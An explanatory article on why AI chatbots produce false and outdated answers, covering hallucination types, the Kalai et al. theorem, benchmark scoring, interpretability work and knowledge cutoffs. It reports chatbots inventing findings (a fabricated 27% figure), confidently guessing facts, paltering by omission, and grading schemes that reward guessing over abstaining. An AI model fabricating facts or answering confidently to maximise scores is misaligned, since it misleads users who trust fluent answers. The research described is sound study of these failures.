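# False and outdated answers from AI chatbots, and why users accept them

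## How a chatbot makes an answer, and the kinds of wrong answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes by predicting what should come next. Many of the answers are right, but some are false and others are outdated. The wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as the right ones, and users often accept them.

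*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) gives an example. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack had published in 2018. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper reports a qualitative study in which members of two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change. The researchers analysed the poems to learn what the writers knew and thought about it. Nobody measured memory, and the figure 27% appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also misdated the paper to 2019. It had the confident tone of an abstract, and Illingworth remarks that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence feel checked. He could not have caught the error from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's.

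### From question to answer

Software first splits the user's text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model adjusts to reflect the surrounding tokens. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

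In symbols, the probability of an answer w₁, w₂, …, wₙ to a prompt x is the product

P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A chatbot generates each word based on all the text before it. If it gives a wrong year in the first sentence, it therefore generates a second sentence to fit that year.

The program chooses each token partly at random, so it does not always pick the most probable one. It divides the tokens' scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, 7.4 times at temperature 0.5, and 1.6 times at temperature 2. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain the randomness as a way to imitate the variety of human writing. As a side effect, two people who ask the same question can get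 different answers.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in the text collection and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This can produce true sentences without a separate store of facts. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) gives the example "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. The model is more likely to go wrong where the text gives less guidance. After "the study found that poetry improved memory by", for example, many percentages fit the pattern about equally well, and the model will still produce one of them unless training has made an admission of ignorance more probable, which it often has not.

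After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample instructions and replies, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems. According to Pantsar and Fabry, developers want this stage to produce coherent language and accurate answers, without harmful or offensive material. These aims can conflict with each other.

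When someone uses the chatbot, the model receives their latest question, normally along with the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any document the user has attached, up to a limit on length. An answer can draw on this text or on the model's parameters, which ordinarily stay fixed after training and so contain no information about later events.

With live search, software sends a query to a search engine or document collection and adds the passages it finds to the conversation before the model writes. The passages shift the probabilities, usually for the better, but the model still produces the answer token by token. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, accepts that search improves accuracy but describes a case where it did not help. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented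 as fact an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* concludes that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. This is right as a description of pretraining and prediction, but somewhat too strong for a whole present-day chatbot, because graded tasks in post-training reward correct answers and search results give the model something better than memory to work from. Still, a fluent sentence is no evidence that anything was checked, since the same calculation that produces correct figures also produced the false 27%.

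### Six kinds of wrong answer

An invented fact is a claim that has no basis. Typical forms are made-up quotations and precise figures for which no record exists, according to *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the research. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, gives the example of a model describing the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

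An invented source is a book, article, court case or web page that does not exist. In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief and ended up with citations to fictitious cases. Searching for the title usually exposes this kind of error.

A real source with an invented finding is harder to catch, because the title, authors and journal are all correct and only someone who opens the work will see that the finding is missing. Illingworth's 27% falls into this category. He now sees a milder error, which he calls the overclaim, more often than outright invention. In an overclaim, the summary reports a correlation as a cause, or presents a limitation that the researchers admitted as a main result. He cites a comparison of 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did.

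A chatbot can make a reasoning or calculation error even when all the information it uses is correct. It may add up a column wrongly, drop a condition, or miss a false premise in the question. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an old trick question that asks how many of each animal Moses took aboard the ark. Language models may answer "two", as people often do, although the ark was Noah's. At least in people, missing knowledge isn't the cause, since most of them know whose ark it was.

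An answer is unfaithful to a supplied document when it contradicts the document or adds to it. Bang and colleagues give a model a text stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where they took place according to the text. "Paris" is the wrong answer, even though the Games were held there, because it contradicts the text. The same fault matters to a student who asks for a summary of a set reading and has to discuss what its author argued.

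An outdated answer was once true, and the chatbot presents it as true now. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training text ends in September 2023. When asked for the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, in 2021. By December 2024, when they assessed the answer, the correct one was Paris. The usual advice to look for a source can backfire here, because many genuine pages support the old answer and a reader who ignores their dates will become more confident in it.

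The kinds overlap. Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the text of his paper or only its title. If he gave it the text, the 27% figure was also unfaithful to a document. Research papers often use a coarser division, set out in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), between "factuality" errors, which conflict with real-world facts, and "faithfulness" errors, which depart from the user's instructions or materials. The six kinds are more useful to a reader because each calls for a different check.

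### Cases that strain the definitions

Below, "hallucination" means a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the sources the model was given. The term covers the first five kinds of wrong answer above, but not outdated answers. Four types of cases are close to the boundaries between these categories.

A model with no good information about a date may produce one anyway and happen to be right. The answer does not count as a hallucination unless the user supplied a document and the date is not in it. In that case it counts because the document does not support it, even though, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) observes, such additions are often accurate. A tally of wrong answers leaves out lucky guesses, so it will make the model look more dependable than it is, since another draw from the same probabilities might have given a different date.

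Bang and colleagues argue that a claim should not count as a hallucination if it was true when the training text ended and has since become false. Such a claim fits the word "false" in the definition, but the model has reproduced its training data correctly. Their practical reason is persuasive. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, but it needs newer information to give the current fact. A claim is outdated only if it was once true. If a model wrongly names the winner of an election held after its training ended, that is an ordinary invention.

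Researchers disagree more sharply about common misconceptions. Many web pages, for example, repeat the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. If a chatbot repeats it too, Bang and colleagues would not call the answer a hallucination, because some of the training data supports it. De Boer and colleagues call a model in this position "misinformed". They have a point about the cause, since the model has not invented anything to fill a gap and the remedy is better data. But outsiders would find their rule difficult to apply, because developers disclose little about their training data. A user who believes the answer is also just as mistaken whether the model learned it or made it up. Under the definition above, a repeated misconception is therefore a hallucination.

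An answer can be correct but still mislead by what it leaves out. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word "paltering" for this. Its example is a statement that an investment fund "has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of the fund's high risks. Someone checking such an answer sentence by sentence would find nothing false, so most counts of hallucinations will miss it.

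### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "bullshit"

The dispute over the term "hallucination" is partly about what causes wrong answers and partly about blame. The word was closer to praise at first. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), image-processing papers from 1985 and 1999 used it for output that was literally false but useful. Critics of the term now object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that a language model has no senses. *Why “Hallucination”?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that the word serves as an excuse because it admits an error while implying that the output is otherwise an accurate report of reality.

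In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false details without recognising them as false. De Boer and colleagues also favour the term for text models. It attributes the error to a gap in knowledge and assigns no blame, since there is no intent to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that patients who confabulate typically misremember their own lives, and a chatbot has no personal past.

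"Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, writing in Undark (2023), argued that this indifference is "baked into the design" of chatbots. On that view, their designers are to blame. The essay in Scientific American extends the charge to true answers, because the same process produces them, and warns that saying programs hallucinate lets programmers and users escape blame. Routledge replies that chatbots lack the ulterior motive of Frankfurt's bullshitter. He adds that a model that responds only to word patterns can still track the truth indirectly, just as a compass helps people find north by responding only to a magnetic field. The disagreement depends largely on whether indirect tracking is enough to rebut a charge of indifference.

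Liang and colleagues offer a way to measure part of this. They compare the probability p that a model assigns to a statement being true with its explicit claim y (1 for true, 0 for false). Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. Near 0, the claims follow the model's own estimates, and a falsehood resembles an honest mistake. (Systematic lying would also score near 0, with r close to −1.) Near 1, the claims have little relation to the estimates. Training on human ratings increased indifference to truth in the models they tested. This suggests that such indifference comes in degrees and that developers influence it, which supports the critics' view of who is to blame more than their claim about the technology itself.

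Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors and write "factually incorrect" or "wrong". Some evidence suggests that framing matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators, but that comparison did not involve the three disputed words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that about 40% of researchers in one study preferred another word, "fabrication", but keeps "hallucination" as the general term. Keeping it is sensible as long as the word is only a label and implies no theory of what happens inside the model or who is at fault.

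## Why models state facts they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, built a general explanation around cases like this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, added experiments. The researchers argue that pretraining leads a model to make some false statements even if its training text contains no errors. They also argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over declining to answer, which gives developers a reason to leave the guesses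 in.

### Producing valid text and recognising it

In pretraining, a model sees only text to imitate, without labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a task that sounds easier, classifying a given text as valid or as an error. They prove that a well-pretrained model that classifies badly must also generate errors, at roughly twice its misclassification rate or more.

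For the proof they assume a finite set of plausible texts, each of them either valid or an error. The training distribution, meaning the wider body of text from which the training collection is a sample, contains only valid ones. They turn the language model into a classifier by looking at the probability it gives to a text. Above a cut-off the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. They test this classifier on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half picked evenly from all the errors. The result is

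err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that consists of errors.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

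The factor of 2 comes from the test mixture, in which each error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|). If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts, the model must have given each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the 1/|E| cut-off as the training distribution does, and any of that probability not on valid texts must be on errors.

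For example, a person's birthday may never appear in the training collection. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the mixture, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

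A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, since that reply counts as valid. The formula accounts for this through δ. If every reply in the training distribution is a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ equals 1 and the formula's minimum error rate falls below zero.

Much therefore depends on δ being small after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues argue briefly that it is. Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to real text. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, multiplying all those probabilities by a single factor and rescaling would lower the loss, so an easy improvement would remain. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches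 the share of rainy days. Calibration in this sense concerns how often a model produces certain texts, not whether a chatbot sounds only as sure as it should.

The proof covers any program that developers fit to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes word by word. A model that drafted whole paragraphs at once would face the same problem with unlisted birthdays. In the proof, the errors come from fitting that distribution, not from word-by-word writing, which critics of "autocomplete" usually blame.

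### Facts that appear only once

The formula depends on how many facts a model had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. After N random draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be new is the number of items drawn exactly once, divided by N.

Suppose a training collection mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, in obituaries. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. In a much larger collection with the same rate, about 20% of further birthday mentions would be of people whose birthdays the collection does not contain.

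The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that a model can do no better than chance on those people. Since the training procedure never saw their birthdays, its result cannot depend on them. One may as well imagine somebody drawing the true dates at random after training has finished. On average the classifier is then wrong half the time about these people, and doubling that half gives back the whole missing share. With a probability of at least 99%,

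err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364.

With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of 0 and 100 million training examples, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million examples it drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them, which is approximately true for very large training sets. This also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so it does not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about the birthdays users ask for.

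The estimate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. A program could memorise every birthday it has seen, pick a date uniformly at random for everyone else, and answer "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text. Its error rate would be very near the singleton rate.

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats such facts many times. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in the pretraining text. In its own tests, models treated nonexistent concepts much as they treated rare ones.

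Invented references fit this account less well. Authors, journals and libraries repeat the title of a published work in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that false references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. This is consistent with their theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that rarity cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is reasonable but does not show how the errors arise.

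"Why Language Models Hallucinate" treats this problem as one of a wider class of errors caused by a poor fit between model and task. Counting letters is the clearest case. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the letters are not directly available to it. R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and counted one D.

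### Why grading rewards a guess

Still, a finished chatbot does not have to guess, because post-training can change what a model does when it lacks a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the joint work, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The second part of the argument is about why it has not.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure.

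Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions assigned 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

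A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. A model that answers with confidence q can expect

q − (1 − q) × L

points, which is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L. The penalty is

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer.

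| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for an error (L) | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The American SAT once used penalties of this kind, as have India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine. Kalai and colleagues propose also printing the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model cannot adjust its caution to a hidden penalty, and the right amount of caution differs between a quiz and a question about the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues would also add such rules to the tests that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have little influence compared with the many tests that reward guessing.

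### What happened on SimpleQA

Their main evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compared two of the company's models on these questions. The Nature article repeated the comparison and also reported a second run with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

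| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Nature, no instruction | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Nature, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini, the older model, comes out slightly ahead in OpenAI's own figures, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. (Both would lose to a program that declined every question.)

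When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini went from answering about 37% of the questions to answering nearly all of them, and it overtook o4-mini. The extra answers, on roughly 62% of the questions, raised its share of right answers by only 6 points. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. So it had mostly been right to abstain, but the usual score counted each abstention as a failure.

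This comparison cannot show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they abstain.

In the larger experiment in the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used four leading models of 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The researchers kept the first answer if they did and replaced it with "I don't know" if they didn't. They scored the models with and without this consistency check, first without mentioning any scoring rule and then with the rule in the question. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

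| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

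The check lowered every model's accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also removed many errors. The second column gives the score with a penalty of 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the first column gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, that share fell from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell by 7 points.

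With the rule stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is somewhat less impressive because the researchers used a different method there. Abstaining would be pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Together, the results show that a developer who can adapt the method to the stated rule need not lose accuracy, but they don't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

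Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still overestimated how often they were right and answered far too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to decline every question.

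### Objections to the argument

Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of models straight from pretraining. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their theorem permits such a program because its δ, the theorem's measure of calibration error, is large.

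The reply is correct, but the example is very different from a chatbot. People want explanations, summaries and drafts, which can't come from a fixed list. The preprint itself cites proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or miss some of the valid text. A developer can therefore avoid errors by giving up some coverage. The loss looks small on SimpleQA, where OpenAI's figures put gpt-5-thinking-mini 2 percentage points below o4-mini for right answers and 49 points below it for wrong ones. Nobody has shown that the trade-off would be as favourable for a long essay or a lesson plan, where a single reply makes dozens of claims and the choice is rarely just whether to answer.

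To abstain at the right times, a model also needs some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. OpenAI argues that this can take less ability than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example implies that deciding when to abstain is harder with partial knowledge than with none, and a model trained on much of the web has partial knowledge of most subjects.

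Another objection is that the theorem describes pretrained models, which hardly anyone uses directly. Its minimum error rate depends on a small δ, and post-training can make δ large. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, its main model of 2023, illustrate the change. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and even write that a model without hallucinations should be poorly calibrated in their sense. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for a present-day chatbot, but it does explain where the tendency to hallucinate comes from and which facts it will affect most.

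The other assumptions are also idealised. The proof that includes questions treats the training text as a set of error-free dialogues, drawn in the same proportions as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher, which is plausible but not something they prove. The birthday calculation also assumes that facts are random and independent of each other, whereas real facts often come with clues. For example, an author's field narrows down the likely titles of their books. Such clues should make some guesses right and the wrong ones more believable.

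The claim that different scoring would produce different models has the least direct support. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each rule and compare the results. They showed that one method scores poorly under the usual rule and well under another, and inferred that developers respond to such scores. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The company's own conduct is mixed evidence, since it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and an explanation based on shared tests spreads the responsibility over the whole field. That does not affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the causal claim.

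Some developers have begun to count errors against their models. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" of 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. It is uncertain whether such scores would carry over to everyday use because, as they admit, users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model could learn to abstain when told that wrong answers are penalized and keep guessing otherwise. Changing the tests would also leave other pressures in place, including the ratings people give answers during post-training.

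### How models recognise names, and how that fails

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if its calculations differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have found such differences. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal numbers into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once.

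*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to find the features in a model that track whether a name is familiar. Researchers collect names the model has learned about, such as Harry Potter, and invented ones, such as Jaime Vasquez. They record which features are active at the last token of each name and score each feature by how well it separates the two groups. The method comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Ferrando and colleagues found that the features for known names suppress refusals in Google's Gemma 2.

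Later work confirmed this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of the steps. When the researchers gave Haiku the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". When they asked which sport Batkin plays, as a user would, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. The question had activated a group of "can't answer" features, which switch on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant and become stronger when a name is unfamiliar. Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" group, so Haiku answers "basketball".

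The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. So post-training had given this model a way to abstain, but a signal of familiarity could switch it off.

That signal can be wrong. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less prominent researcher. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name but had no separate test of whether it had learned the particular fact. This may partly explain the puzzle about references, since people tend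 to ask for publications by authors with familiar names. It would also make questions about obscure details of famous people riskier than questions about obscure people, at least in a model built like this one.

The evidence is partial. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Under the simple account, activating the "unknown name" features during the question about Michael Jordan should have produced a refusal, but it did not. The researchers probably found only some of the features involved.

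Kazei found a different failure in smaller models. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. Of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, it got about two-thirds wrong and declined none. Asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and Kazei concludes that the year triggered the refusals, rather than any internal sign of uncertainty.

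Kazei could also predict from the model's internal state, before it produced a word, whether it would refuse or answer wrongly. These predictions were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictions from the question alone, and for a small version of Gemma 2 the gain was 16.3 points. Shifting Qwen's internal state in the direction of refusal made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them became actual refusals. Shifting it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers intact. This direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins and to have little to do with what the model has learned.

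Kazei also looked for a feature specific to wrong answers and found none. Inside Qwen, a wrong answer looked like an ordinary attempt to answer, but without the fact. Word probabilities averaged about 0.90 per token in right answers and 0.86 in the rest, with a large overlap, so even someone who could see these probabilities would often fail to tell the two apart.

Models differ a good deal in how readily they state facts they do not know, and training may be the reason. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise named people and projects, found that some models mostly declined to describe people they did not recognise, while others always produced a confident biography. In Kazei's comparison, the internal state of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether its answers would be right better than the wording of the questions did, by 21 to 25 percentage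 points on two public sets of questions. The margins for Qwen were much smaller. During post-training for Llama 3, Meta identified questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent in the published descriptions of Qwen3 or Gemma. This is weak evidence that such training works, because the comparison covers only three small models that differ in many other respects, but it comes closer to testing the idea than the argument about scoring does.

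## Why answers are out of date, and what live search changes

A chatbot can also be wrong because a fact has changed since its model learned it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. The area of Hòa Hiệp commune, previously in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. A model that still gives the old province is repeating outdated information rather than making something up.

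In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 language models about this reform. Most of the models that had learned about it still answered from the old map by default. Such errors occur partly because old facts usually outnumber new ones in the training text, and partly because a model cannot detect how much time has passed since its training ended.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff as a single month. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows how one date can mislead, using the hypothetical case of someone who takes tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, although the version of the tax code it learned best is from 2022. A model's "effective cutoff" for a source, as the paper defines it, is the date of the version the model learned best, and it can differ from source to source.

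To measure it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each token in turn. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

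Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama, a newer model, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Both collections are open, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web, and a copy made in 2023 still contains many page versions dating back to 2016. Developers tried to delete duplicates, but their software often missed pages that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The Pile avoided this partly because its makers had deliberately included their Wikipedia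 copy three times. When developers trained another version of one model without those repeats, that version had an earlier effective cutoff.

New York Times articles showed no such gap. Publishers rarely rewrite old articles, so models have few competing versions to learn. The problem mainly affects pages that people keep revising, such as encyclopaedia entries and official guidance, and users often go to these for current facts. The models in the study are old, and developers of leading models disclose too little for anyone to search their data in the same way. But old pages are still online, so the cause of the problem probably remains.

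*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated language models' training cutoffs without access to their training data. It used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. People could not have answered these questions reliably before the events. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score dropped. The table shows the estimated cutoffs for six models from 2024 and 2025, alongside the cutoffs that their developers stated and those that the models gave when asked.

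| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
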